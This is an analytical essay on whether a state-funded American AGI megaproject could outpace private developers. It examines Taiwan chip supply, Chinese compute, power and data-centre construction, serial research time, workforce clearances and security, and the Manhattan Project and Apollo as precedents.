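The supply of advanced chips depends on Taiwan. TSMC makes more than 90% of the world's leading-edge chips, and it makes nearly all of its 2-nanometre chips there. Its Arizona factories don't remove this dependence, because TSMC does all of its advanced packaging in Asia. Wafers made in Arizona have to go to Taiwan to be packaged into finished AI chips.

The United States is trying to make more of its chips at home. TSMC announced another $100 billion of investment in Arizona and plans at least two packaging plants there. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said less than 2% of the cutting-edge chips used in America had been made there, and that new factories would raise this to 40% and then 50%. But factories still under construction in 2027 wouldn't help during a crisis that year.

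A Chinese invasion or blockade of Taiwan would cut off most new AI chips for everyone, including the megaproject. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Without Taiwan's TSMC it would barely grow, since Samsung and Intel are the only other companies making leading-edge chips and have less than a tenth of the market between them. Fighting could also disrupt shipments of Korean memory. Existing data centres would keep running, but their owners would struggle to replace failed chips.

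Pooling compute would bring a larger gain under a blockade than in peacetime. A private developer with a quarter of the project's compute normally needs about a year to catch up by buying new chips. With no new chips for sale, it could catch up only by taking chips from other companies. The project might therefore reach AGI several years before private developers would under the same blockade, though probably later than they would have in peacetime.

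A government could prepare for a blockade of Taiwan by stockpiling chips or paying for American packaging plants. A stockpile would provide extra chips in a blockade only if they had sat unused until then, and AI chips become outdated quickly. Packaging plants would keep some production going, but in peacetime they would mostly package chips that Taiwan could have packaged sooner and more cheaply. Both measures would be reasonable insurance, but they would do little to bring AGI forward unless a blockade happened.

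### What a Chinese project could muster

China's government could probably gather its companies' chips more easily than the American government could, but there are fewer to gather. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese organisations can use the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, including about a million that they rent through foreign cloud services, according to ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Even if a Chinese project got all of them, it would have less compute than OpenAI will probably have at the end of 2026.

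The think tank expects China's total capacity to reach 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027, about 65% of it from American-designed chips. The remaining capacity, roughly 3 million H100-equivalents, would come mostly from Chinese chips. The US government could cut off cloud access and further chip sales, but it couldn't take back chips already in China.

China's own production is far smaller. Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's computing output. Huawei's production also depends partly on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that China stockpiled before the United States restricted sales in December 2024. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Using only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1% of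 what Nvidia could make that year.

Smuggling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would raise Huawei's output, but it would still be far below Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers provide in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion. This would raise Huawei's output to about 11% of Nvidia's. Even under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, well below Nvidia's expected output in 2028.

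By then, logic dies would be a problem as well as memory. Export controls keep advanced lithography machines out of China, so Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), which makes Huawei's logic dies, can fit only about half as many transistors per unit area as TSMC. Nvidia had 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei could get domestically. Epoch AI expects this gap to shrink to 11 times by 2028, while Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from about three times to nine.

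Money doesn't seem to be the main limit. China plans to invest around $295 billion in a national AI computing network between 2026 and 2030 (Raymond, 2026, *Top 5 Data Center Projects in China 2026*). Enki AI's *China AI Data Center Expansion, $295 B State Plan*, citing Reuters, adds that at least 80% of the hardware must be Chinese. The planned investment averages $59 billion a year. Spending half of that on Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, at Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 each, would buy about 1.5 million chips a year. Huawei is expected to make only about that many chips in 2026, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have already ordered some of them.

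Satellite images of one site show how the shortage affects Chinese data centres. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* summarised a study of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. The study estimated that it had 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, which had the most of any data centre Epoch knew of.

Epoch AI first measured the rooftop cooling equipment at Horinger, which shows how much heat the buildings can remove and so roughly how much electricity they can use. It then estimated which chips were inside from Huawei's sales, allowing for the delay between sale and installation. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that the researchers checked the result against the site's electrical substation and backup generators. They estimated that the site had about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, which Epoch AI's *Huawei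 Horinger* (2026) counts as equivalent to 81,000 H100s.

Horinger uses a lot of electricity for that much compute. It has 170 megawatts of capacity for its computers, about 18% of the 946 megawatts that Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives for Colossus 2. China can build and power large data centres, but it needs more than twice as much electricity for the same amount of computing. The site also costs about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with about $50,000 in American estimates from 2024 and 2025.

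The gap between the largest sites will probably widen. Horinger should reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. According to Epoch AI, Meta plans to have 3.7 million by then at its Hyperion site in Louisiana, so Horinger would be less than 4% as large. American plans could slip, but only a long delay would let Horinger keep up.

A Chinese state project could combine several sites. The AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at another data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode (2026). These chips would provide about as much computing power as Horinger has now, but they are half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek wants to use them to serve users rather than for training, so its customers would lose capacity if the state took the chips for an AGI project.

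A change in American export policy could increase China's computing power faster than Chinese chip factories could. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Even one million H200s, roughly the reported limit, would add more than Huawei's entire output in 2026.

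Chinese AI models are closer to American ones than you would expect from the difference in compute. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training, yet leading Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. If training runs grow 4x a year, a 16-fold advantage would put China two years behind. One reason the gap is smaller is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This helps a country stay close to the leader, but an American project trying to reach AGI first would have no stronger model to learn from.

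## Could power and data centres be built in time?

A megaproject could probably find enough electricity by the end of 2027 if it spread its chips over many sites, but not if it needed them all in one place. Berg and Ho estimated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts. The real figure is more likely 18 to 30 gigawatts, though companies are already arranging most of that for chips they will install anyway. State funding could shorten the time investors spend waiting for returns, but would do much less to speed up construction.

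### Checking the 7.4 gigawatts

Berg and Ho start with a server that holds eight H100s and draws 10,200 watts, or 1,275 watts per chip. Adding 10% for cooling and other overheads brings this to about 1,400 watts, so 27 million H100s would need about 38 gigawatts. They assume that energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, so the project's newer chips would need less.

Efficiency gains alone can't explain the drop from 38 gigawatts to 7.4. The average chip would have to be five times as efficient as an H100, which would take almost five years at 40% a year, and the project would buy its chips over three years. But Berg and Ho also assume 40% utilisation. Multiplying 38 by 0.4 gives 15 gigawatts, which about two years of efficiency gains would reduce to 7.4. So they seem to have applied the 40% utilisation to the chips' electricity use as well as their output.

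A chip waiting for data does less arithmetic but still draws a lot of power. According to Epoch AI, large AI data centres typically draw 60–80% of their capacity on average, and they need enough capacity for their peaks. Without the factor of 0.4, Berg and Ho's method gives 7.4 / 0.4, or 18.5 gigawatts.

OpenAI's data centres suggest an even higher figure. The company had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025 for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. At that ratio, 27 million would need 30 gigawatts. This is only a partial check, because Epoch AI worked out the number of chips from the power capacity, but its separate estimate from OpenAI's cloud spending was broadly similar.

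The answer depends heavily on which chips the project has:

| Hardware | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent | Gigawatts for 27 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100, on Berg and Ho's figures | 1.4 | 38 |
| Amazon's chips at New Carlisle | 1.5 | 41 |
| Colossus 2 | 1.2 | 32 |
| Nvidia GB200 (Blackwell generation) | 1.0 | 27 |
| Nvidia Rubin, 16-bit numbers | 0.6 | 17 |
| Nvidia Rubin, 8-bit numbers | 0.3 | 7.6 |

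The figures for New Carlisle and Colossus 2 use Epoch AI's November estimates of each site's chips and computing equipment. They add Epoch AI's standard allowances of 20% and 40% for cooling and other overheads. The GB200 row comes from Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, which calculates that 10 gigawatts could run about 3.7 million of these chips. For Rubin, Nvidia specifies a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 chips.

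The last row almost matches Berg and Ho's estimate. A project that used only Rubin chips and trained with 8-bit numbers could run on about 7.4 gigawatts. But a project that pooled existing chips would get many older ones. If half its computing power came from GB200s and half from Rubins, measured with 16-bit numbers, it would need about 22 gigawatts.

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the capacity of the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts in late 2025. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives a lower figure of "over 10 gigawatts" for the 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide, but this probably covers only the chips. Epoch AI found that chips account for about 40% of an AI data centre's power use, so 10 gigawatts for chips would mean about 25 gigawatts in total. A project with many chips from 2023 and 2024 could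 therefore need more than 30 gigawatts.

### Is power still easier to get than chips?

Berg and Ho were optimistic about power partly because companies planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. That would meet a need for 7.4 gigawatts, but less than half of a need for 18.5 gigawatts.

A better reason to think the country has enough power is that a project taking over data centre chips where they stand would get their power supply too. American data centres will probably be running around 27 million H100-equivalents by about the end of 2026, and their owners have already arranged the electricity.

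The country would need extra power for new chips, but less than the chips would use. A $250 billion project would get seven or eight million H100-equivalents in a year, which would use seven or eight gigawatts at about one kilowatt each. Many of those chips would otherwise have gone to other companies, and the project could rent the buildings and power connections those companies could no longer fill. If only 36% of the project's chips were additional, as in the case where chip supply responds weakly to price, the country would need about three gigawatts more than without the project.

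*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, rests on the premise that electricity is the tightest limit on American computing capacity. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. But Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman and two colleagues at Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power was less of a bottleneck than people thought.

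The chip market supports Ho and Edelman's view. Memory makers have sold out and the price of renting a chip has risen, whereas buyers who couldn't power more chips would eventually stop ordering them. Chips therefore look like a tighter limit than power for the country as a whole, even if Zuckerberg is right about particular sites.

That could change, because each year's new AI chips need about 1.8x as much electricity as the previous year's. Their combined computing power grows about 2.5x a year, according to Epoch AI, while their energy efficiency improves about 1.4x. If the project expanded chip production, it would also have to expand the power supply.

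### Ways to get power quickly

Natural gas is the most likely source of a large amount of new electricity. Berg and Ho put the cost of plants for 7.4 gigawatts at about $8 billion, or $1,100 per kilowatt. At that price, 30 gigawatts would cost about $32 billion. Prices have probably risen since, but even at three times that price, the plants would cost less than one year of a Manhattan-sized budget.

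Getting equipment delivered is the harder part. Kaufman (2025) reported that GE Vernova, the leading American maker of gas turbines, had a backlog of orders roughly a decade long. A priority order could put the project at the front of the queue, but a power company or a private data centre might then wait longer.

The United States has built gas plants on this scale before. It added a net 250 gigawatts of gas capacity between 2000 and 2010, or 25 gigawatts a year, according to Epoch AI's 2024 study. Repeating that would also require more drilling and new pipelines.

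| What has to happen | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Build a gas or solar plant | Under 2 years |
| Bring new gas turbines and engines into service | 2–5 years |
| Get a large transformer | Up to 2 years |
| Connect a data centre of 200 megawatts or more to the grid | Over 4.5 years |
| Connect a new power plant to the grid | About 5 years on average |
| Open a nuclear plant | 5–10 years |
| Complete a long-distance transmission line | About 10 years |

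Most of these estimates date from 2024 and 2025. The ranges for turbines and nuclear power come from the National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI*, and the turbine range includes more than construction.

Developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating electricity on site. The first stage of Colossus in Memphis ran on hundreds of megawatts of on-site generation. Scaling this up is difficult because a gigawatt of gas generation needs a large pipeline. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre with more than a gigawatt of off-grid power. Companies usually treat on-site generation as temporary, until the grid connection is ready.

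Solar power can also grow quickly. Maximum solar output on the main Texas grid rose from 4 gigawatts in December 2020 to 29.8 gigawatts in September 2025, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*. But a training run continues through the night, so it would also need power from batteries or gas plants.

The fastest option may be to use the existing grid better. Utilities build enough capacity for the few hours a year when demand is highest, and much of it is idle the rest of the time. Norris and colleagues (2025), cited by Epoch AI, found that the American grid could supply another 76 gigawatts to data centres if the data centres reduced their use for about 22 hours a year. A company with paying customers might not want to do that, but a research project would lose very little by slowing a training run for 22 hours.

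Berg and Ho also consider taking electricity from existing plants. They suggest expanding a planned site at Abilene in Texas or Homer City in Pennsylvania to 7.4 gigawatts, using nearby coal, gas and nuclear plants. They calculate that this would take about 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's. At 18.5 gigawatts, the shares rise to about 10% and 29%, and neither site could reach that level with only the nearby plants they name. Abilene's planned supply plus the three Texas plants comes to 9.2 gigawatts, and the Pennsylvania total is 8.2.

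Taking that much power from homes and factories would be very unpopular, and the government may lack the authority now that the Defense Production Act's requisition powers have lapsed. A priority contract could still give the project first claim on a plant's output.

### One giant site or many

Colossus 2 is the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI tracks. In late November 2026, it had 1,246 megawatts for its computing equipment and about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI had put it at 946 megawatts in early November. A single site with 27 million H100-equivalents would have 18 times the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

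If the record for computing capacity at a single site kept doubling every seven months, starting from Colossus 2, one site would reach 27 million H100-equivalents in the spring of 2029. The record for power has doubled about every ten months, according to Epoch AI. Power has grown more slowly than computing capacity (2.3x a year compared with 3.3x) because chips have become 40% more efficient each year.

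Known construction plans fall short of both trends. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the planned site with the most power, should have 2.26 gigawatts for its computers in the second quarter of 2028. A ten-month doubling time would give more than four gigawatts by then. Developers could still announce bigger sites, but they would have to start building soon. Even Meta's Hyperion, the planned site with the most computing capacity in Epoch AI's data, would have about a seventh of the computing power needed for a centralised training run as large as Berg and Ho's.

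A project can avoid this problem by splitting a training run across several sites. Each site keeps a copy of the model, processes part of every batch of training data and calculates how the model's internal numbers should change. The sites then exchange and combine these changes, update their copies and begin the next batch.

In an October 2025 study, Epoch AI tested whether this could work for a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a quarter of Berg and Ho's headline figure. Its hypothetical network had 23 data centres beside gas plants in the eastern United States, each with 300–800 megawatts of spare capacity, connected by a 4,800-kilometre fibre-optic ring.

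The run would need about 1.8 million updates in 100 days, so each batch would take about five seconds. Signals travel around the ring in 24 milliseconds. Sending the changes for a 72-trillion-parameter model takes longer, but with links of six petabits a second the whole exchange would take about 220 milliseconds. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, the exchanges would add at most five days to the run.

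Each link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable. The network would still cost only $410 million, compared with about $90 billion for the data-centre buildings and $150 billion for the servers. The main burden would be the time and effort developers would need to get permits in many states, write more complicated software and find ways to cope with broken links.

Companies have split training between locations on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested training a much smaller model, with 340 billion parameters, across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Both used far fewer than 23 sites, so the engineering remains unproven at full scale.

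Training needs a single site only if the method requires chips to exchange data much more often than once per batch. The trend is currently towards less frequent exchange, because developers now use more of their compute to generate training data and train models on practice tasks, and separate sites can do most of this work independently. Companies still prefer large campuses, partly because a future method could need more communication.

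A government would have fairly good reason to link existing data centres rather than wait for a new power station. Together, the five largest American sites would give one training run access to about 4.9 million H100-equivalents, more than three times what Colossus 2 has. The government would have to install the fibre and persuade or compel five owners to cooperate.

### What state money would speed up

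Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued for Epoch AI in September 2025 that growth in AI companies' compute would soon slow. Investors are unlikely to spend a trillion dollars at once on something that may not pay off. They would rather pay for a tenfold expansion, see what it earns and then decide on the next. Each expansion also takes longer to build than the last:

| What the developer needs | Compute investment | Lead time |
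|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million–$1 billion | 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| An upgraded chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

One estimate is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time, though the effect could be smaller. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that amount was growing 2.2x a year. If that growth continued, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030. The same analysis expected longer lead times to delay it until around 2035.

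A government could remove the part of this delay that comes from investors waiting for one project to finish before funding the next, but not the construction time itself. Suppose investors pay for a $3 billion data centre that takes 18 months to build, wait for it to open, then pay for a $30 billion site that takes two and a half years. Finally, they commit $300 billion, which requires a new chip factory and takes another four and a half years. The whole sequence takes eight and a half years. A government that started all three projects on the same day would finish in four and a half, because the factory would still take that long.

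The four years saved in this example are an upper limit, because real investors don't wait for one project to finish before starting another. They have been especially impatient since Edelman and Ho published their work. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026 instead of increasing it 2.2x, and lenders financed Anthropic's $50 billion plan when it was far larger than the company's annual revenue. If private investors hardly wait for returns, a government can save little time, though it would save much more if those investors lost confidence.

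Edelman and Ho also mention that developers learn from each increase in scale whether their methods still work, so a government that skipped several steps might build the wrong kind of data centre. Public funding could cover the loss, but spending more wouldn't reveal in advance how to avoid it.

Utilities are reluctant to build power lines for a young AI company that might go bankrupt. State backing would help, because the federal government is a much safer customer. The government could also apply for permits and order transformers before anyone had chosen the final design, at the risk of wasting some of them.

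There is less room to speed up construction itself, because private developers already build very fast. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, when a project of that size typically took about two years. Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less. Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion to be finished in late 2029 or 2030, but in November 2026 Epoch AI projected that it would be finished in 2028.

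Some steps are hard to shorten even with more money. When Epoch AI estimates opening dates from satellite images, it assumes that workers need 150 days after finishing the roof to fit out the building, install the servers and connect the network. A government that began a gigawatt site in January 2027 might therefore open part of it that year, but would probably not have the full gigawatt until late 2028. For the first year or more, the government would depend on sites that companies had already built or started.

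### Which local obstacles a federal project could override

Local opposition could delay private sites more than engineering does. Texas paused grid approvals in August 2026, and the November ballot measures added more restrictions. One speaker in *14 Ways of Looking at AI*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, said that Americans resisted big power projects even when the electricity was for their own homes, and that companies now want them to accept nuclear plants for a technology that may take their jobs.

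A federal project could get around many of the ballot measures. Local zoning rules generally don't bind the federal government when it builds on its own land, and it can take private land if it pays compensation. Berg and Ho point out that the Manhattan Project forced people to leave their homes. In July 2025, the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for AI data centres and new power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Paducah, Savannah River and Oak Ridge, which was part of the Manhattan Project.

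The legal protection would be weaker for a company that owned its data centre and only sold computing time to the government. A local ban could still apply to the data centre unless Congress passed a law overriding it. That matters because most proposals rely on contracts with companies, and few existing data centres are on federal land.

Texas would be harder to overrule because it runs its own grid, mostly outside the control of federal energy regulators, so the project couldn't simply ask them to approve a connection. The energy secretary can order power plants to run and grids to connect during an emergency, including in Texas, but using that power for a research programme would invite lawsuits. The project could instead generate its own electricity at a federal site or build in another state.

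State pollution rules are another obstacle, especially for on-site gas turbines. Federal facilities normally have to follow them, although the Clean Air Act lets the president exempt a facility if the country's "paramount interest" requires it. Even with every exemption, the project would have to compete with private data centres for turbines, transformers and electricians.

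## Would researchers, experiments and organisation keep pace?

Researchers, experiments and organisation would probably not keep pace with the chips. OpenAI took about two years to make the tenfold jump in training compute from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and much of that time went on preparation and debugging, which extra chips speed up only a little. A government project would face the same delays and add some of its own. The strictest security standard would probably require new data centres, which would take longer to build than the year or so that pooling chips could save. Past crash programmes did save time, but often by paying several teams to try different methods at once, which merging the AI companies could prevent.

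### Work that has to happen in order

Some steps in a project need the results of earlier ones, so adding people or machines can't make them overlap. The time these steps take is called serial time. Levin and Maas illustrate it with the saying that nine women can't have a baby in one month.

Much of the time it takes to train a frontier model goes to steps that must happen in sequence. Developers first train a series of small models and measure how their errors fall as compute grows, to help choose the large model's size and data. They then do larger trial runs, called de-risking runs, to find faults that don't appear at smaller scales. The main run follows and lasts for months. Developers then use what they learned from it to design the next model.

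Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, gives the effect of extra resources on a project like this. If a fraction s of the time is serial and extra resources make everything else k times as fast, then:

new time / old time = s + (1 − s) / k

For a project that would otherwise take 24 months, that gives:

| Serial share | Everything else 4 times as fast | Unlimited resources |
|---|---|---|
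| 25% | 10.5 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 15 months | 12 months |
| 75% | 19.5 months | 18 months |

If half the work in a two-year project has to be done in sequence, making the rest four times as fast saves nine months, and unlimited resources would save only three more. Developers don't publish enough detail for outsiders to calculate the sequential share, but OpenAI's staff have discussed GPT-4.5 at some length.

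### Two years for one tenfold step

The GPT-4.5 team planned and tested for about a year before the main training run, according to *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, Deciphr AI's automated summary of a video in which team members described the project. The people designing the model and those building the computer systems worked closely together for the last six to nine months of that year.

No single OpenAI cluster had enough compute for the run, so the company had to train across several, which meant changing the software it had used for GPT-4. Amin Tootoonchian, its chief system architect, explains this in *GPT 4.5*, a page of transcribed excerpts from the same video. The team had done several very large de-risking runs but still started the main run with unsolved problems, and at one stage the estimated time to completion was two years. Fixing faults during the run brought the estimate down.

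One fault caused occasional crashes, perhaps once in every hundred or thousand training steps. The engineers voted on the most likely cause, and the correct one got the fewest votes. It was a bug in a simple addition function in PyTorch, the open-source software they were using, and fixing it also solved several problems that had seemed unrelated. More engineers could have checked more possible causes at once, but they would still have needed a large run to produce the crashes.

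PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future*, citing a December 2024 Wall Street Journal report, says that OpenAI had carried out at least two large training runs, each lasting months, and that Microsoft had expected the model by mid-2024. According to ITdaily, the first run was slower than planned. OpenAI released the model in February 2025, about eight months later than Microsoft had expected.

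Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, that he didn't think GPT-4.5's training run had been unusual, because developers often stop a large run, work out what is going wrong and restart it. If he's right, these delays come with larger runs, and a megaproject would probably face them too.

Berg and Ho's project would have to move much faster than OpenAI did. A 500-fold increase over Grok 3 is about 2.7 tenfold steps. Grok 3 came out 34 months before the end of 2027, so the project would have to complete a tenfold step every 12 or 13 months.

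xAI is a good reason to think that this isn't hopeless. Musk founded the company in 2023, and it trained Grok 3, then the largest known model, in less than two years. But xAI could learn from what others had already done. OpenAI's team said that retraining a model like GPT-4 had become much easier since the first attempt. A megaproject trying to get ahead of everyone else would have fewer examples to follow.

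### Trying several things at once

A rich project could try to save time by starting several large training runs at once instead of one after another, giving each a different design and keeping the best. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses an illustrative cost of $200 million for GPT-4.5's pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of general data. Ten such runs would cost $2 billion, or about 1.5% of a Manhattan-sized annual budget.

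The project would learn less from ten simultaneous runs than from ten in sequence, because researchers couldn't use the result of one run to improve the next. All ten might also contain the same bug. Ten simultaneous runs would need ten times the chips of a single run, so the project could do this only with models well below the largest it could train.

GPT-5 suggests that the largest possible training run isn't always the fastest way to improve a model. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training, in which a model learns from general data, as on post-training, which then teaches it particular kinds of work. Around September 2024, researchers found post-training methods that achieved similar performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. OpenAI applied these methods to a smaller model and released GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-4.5, probably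 using less training compute than GPT-4.5 had needed.

Epoch AI argues that OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5 because it had neither the time nor the compute for the necessary experiments. Larger models take longer to work through practice tasks, and people need time to design the tasks. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, and the limited supply of practice tasks is one reason it couldn't grow faster.

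A government could help with this limit by paying thousands of programmers, scientists and other professionals to write and check tasks at the same time, since one person's task rarely depends on another's. This might speed up research more than spending the same money on chips. But it would help only if the project also had enough compute to test which tasks improved the model.

### When AI does some of the research

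AI has already shortened the human part of the work. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) cites insiders who said that AI was writing as much as half the code at some leading developers in February 2025. Harris and Harris run Gladstone AI, a consultancy that studies national-security risks from AI. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its own software, according to the company.

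OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its systems could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed someone to step in. So by late 2026 AI had reduced the limit set by the number of skilled researchers, but had not removed it.

AI systems can write test code, look for bugs overnight and run more experiments in parallel, but they can't make a three-month training run finish in a week. If six months of the 24-month GPT-4.5 project had gone on coding and debugging, and AI had made that work three times as fast, the project would have taken 20 months.

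Private developers already have these tools, so most of that gain belongs in the baseline. The megaproject's advantage would be its extra chips. As the human work gets faster, researchers spend a larger share of their time waiting for experiments. A project with four times the compute could run many more experiments at once.

### A small and international workforce

GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort, according to Deciphr AI. Aschenbrenner imagined a core government team of a few hundred researchers. If each of the five largest American developers has 300 to 1,000 people who know how to design and train frontier models, the pool is 1,500 to 5,000. This is only a guess at the order of magnitude, and far fewer of them could lead such a project.

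The government couldn't enlarge that group much in two or three years. It would mostly move people between employers, so any gain would have to come from giving them more compute or getting them to share what they know.

Many researchers might not be able to join the project because they are foreign nationals. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that "well over 50%" of researchers at frontier developers were born abroad and that a fairly high proportion were Chinese nationals. This is one person's impression, and many people born abroad have become American citizens. For example, if 60% of 3,000 researchers were born abroad and half of those were now citizens, 900 would still be foreign nationals.

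Foreign nationals can't normally hold an American security clearance. Harris and Harris suggest expanding the Limited Access Authorization, which lets national laboratories employ some of them on classified work. They also want a new vetting process, because national-security officials told them that the existing one for top-secret clearances was too slow and missed useful information. Researchers would answer questions about their relatives and past travel, and would then be monitored continuously. They would also have to hand over personal phones and laptops for inspection. Harris and Harris accept that such measures slow research and frustrate the people doing it.

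The Manhattan Project had the same problem and was surprisingly flexible about it. Enrico Fermi, who led the construction of the first nuclear reactor, was officially an enemy alien for most of 1942. General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, ordered Robert Oppenheimer's clearance in July 1943, when Oppenheimer had been running the Los Alamos laboratory for months. The project also let in Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who gave the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* concludes that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. They tested theirs in 1949, so if that is right, spying saved them two or three years.

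Pay would be another obstacle if researchers had to become civil servants. Ordinary federal salaries are capped at a little under $200,000 a year, while top AI researchers can earn millions and often own shares in their employers. The government could avoid the cap by hiring a contractor, as it did when the University of California ran Los Alamos. Persuading researchers to accept secrecy would be harder. Academics who couldn't publish would lose part of what attracts them to the work, and others could stay with a private developer if the government left one in business.

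Levin and Maas also warn that national-security policies on immigration and intellectual property could disrupt research outside the project. If foreign researchers left the country as a result, private AI progress could slow, and the project would look more successful by comparison even if AGI arrived no sooner.

### What a secure project would need

Harris and Harris spent a year investigating how to secure a national project and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators who inspected a working data centre with them. They use a scale of five security levels that RAND published in 2024. The fourth level should withstand most ordinary operations by the most capable intelligence agencies, and the fifth should withstand those agencies' highest-priority operations. Harris and Harris think superintelligence would need the fifth level.

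An expert who often works with AI companies said that level four would take at least 18 to 24 months and a "massive investment". Had the companies started when the report came out in April 2025, they would have finished between October 2026 and April 2027 at the earliest. Level five would almost certainly need new data centres.

Part of the reason is that leaked radio signals, sounds and vibrations can reveal what computers are doing. Protection can involve metal shielding and minimum distances between sensitive equipment and air ducts, which builders have to plan from the start. Level five also requires cutting the network off from the outside world, inspecting devices regularly and formally checking the design of important components. Many components come from China, and the Taiwanese company ASPEED makes 70% of the small chips that monitor and control servers.

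The building is also vulnerable. One operator thought an attacker could disable a data centre with equipment costing less than $20,000, and the operator's security chief expected repairs to take at least six months. Harris and Harris value the facility at $2 billion and say that simple additions would block the cheapest version of the attack.

These standards are hard to meet with the quickest ways of getting compute. Pooling depends on existing data centres, which probably couldn't reach level five. If the government began building a gigawatt site in January 2027, it would probably not finish until late 2028, even without the extra protection. Linking distant sites adds another weakness. Former cyber operators told Harris and Harris that even private fibre-optic connections between data centres were highly vulnerable.

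If the government waited for a level-five site before starting frontier training, security would delay the project by around two years and cancel the whole gain from pooling. It could instead start in existing data centres with better guards and tighter access, then move the most sensitive work when new buildings opened. That would save time but leave the early research exposed to theft. Current and former researchers told Harris and Harris that a single idea could make training ten times as efficient and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes.

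It's hard to judge how well founded all this is, because Harris and Harris rely heavily on anonymous interviews and removed many details from the published version. Their claim that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer is plausible, but the public can't check it. The construction problem is easier to believe, since a building is easier to secure while it's being designed than after it's finished. However, they think that if superintelligence is less than about two years away, the United States probably already has enough chips, and some of the new infrastructure might not matter.

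### How earlier crash programmes bought time

The Manhattan Project's managers didn't know in 1942 which method would produce enough material for a bomb. They dropped centrifuges but went ahead with two other ways of enriching uranium and built reactors to make plutonium. In 1944 they added a third enrichment method. They began the huge gaseous-diffusion plant at Oak Ridge before anyone had a satisfactory material for its filters.

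No single enrichment plant could fully enrich the uranium in time, so the managers ran it through the plants in sequence, finishing with the electromagnetic one. In 1944, scientists found that plutonium wouldn't work in the simple gun-type bomb they had planned. Los Alamos reorganised that summer around a harder design, implosion, and tested it successfully in July 1945. A cheaper programme with only one method could easily have stalled.

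Historians have no agreed figure for how much the Manhattan Project sped up the development of the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union took four years to build one after making its programme a priority in 1945, and Britain took almost six after deciding to build one in January 1947. If the United States had waited until the war ended and moved at a similar speed, it would have had a bomb between about 1949 and 1951. On that assumption, the project saved four to six years.

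Apollo saved time partly by combining tests. Engineers had expected to add the Saturn V rocket's stages one at a time, flying each new stage only after the previous one had worked. In 1963, NASA's George Mueller ordered them to fly the complete rocket from the first launch. It first flew in November 1967 and carried people around the Moon on only its third flight, in December 1968. Haste also contributed to a fire during a ground test in January 1967 that killed three astronauts, and NASA didn't fly another crew until October 1968.

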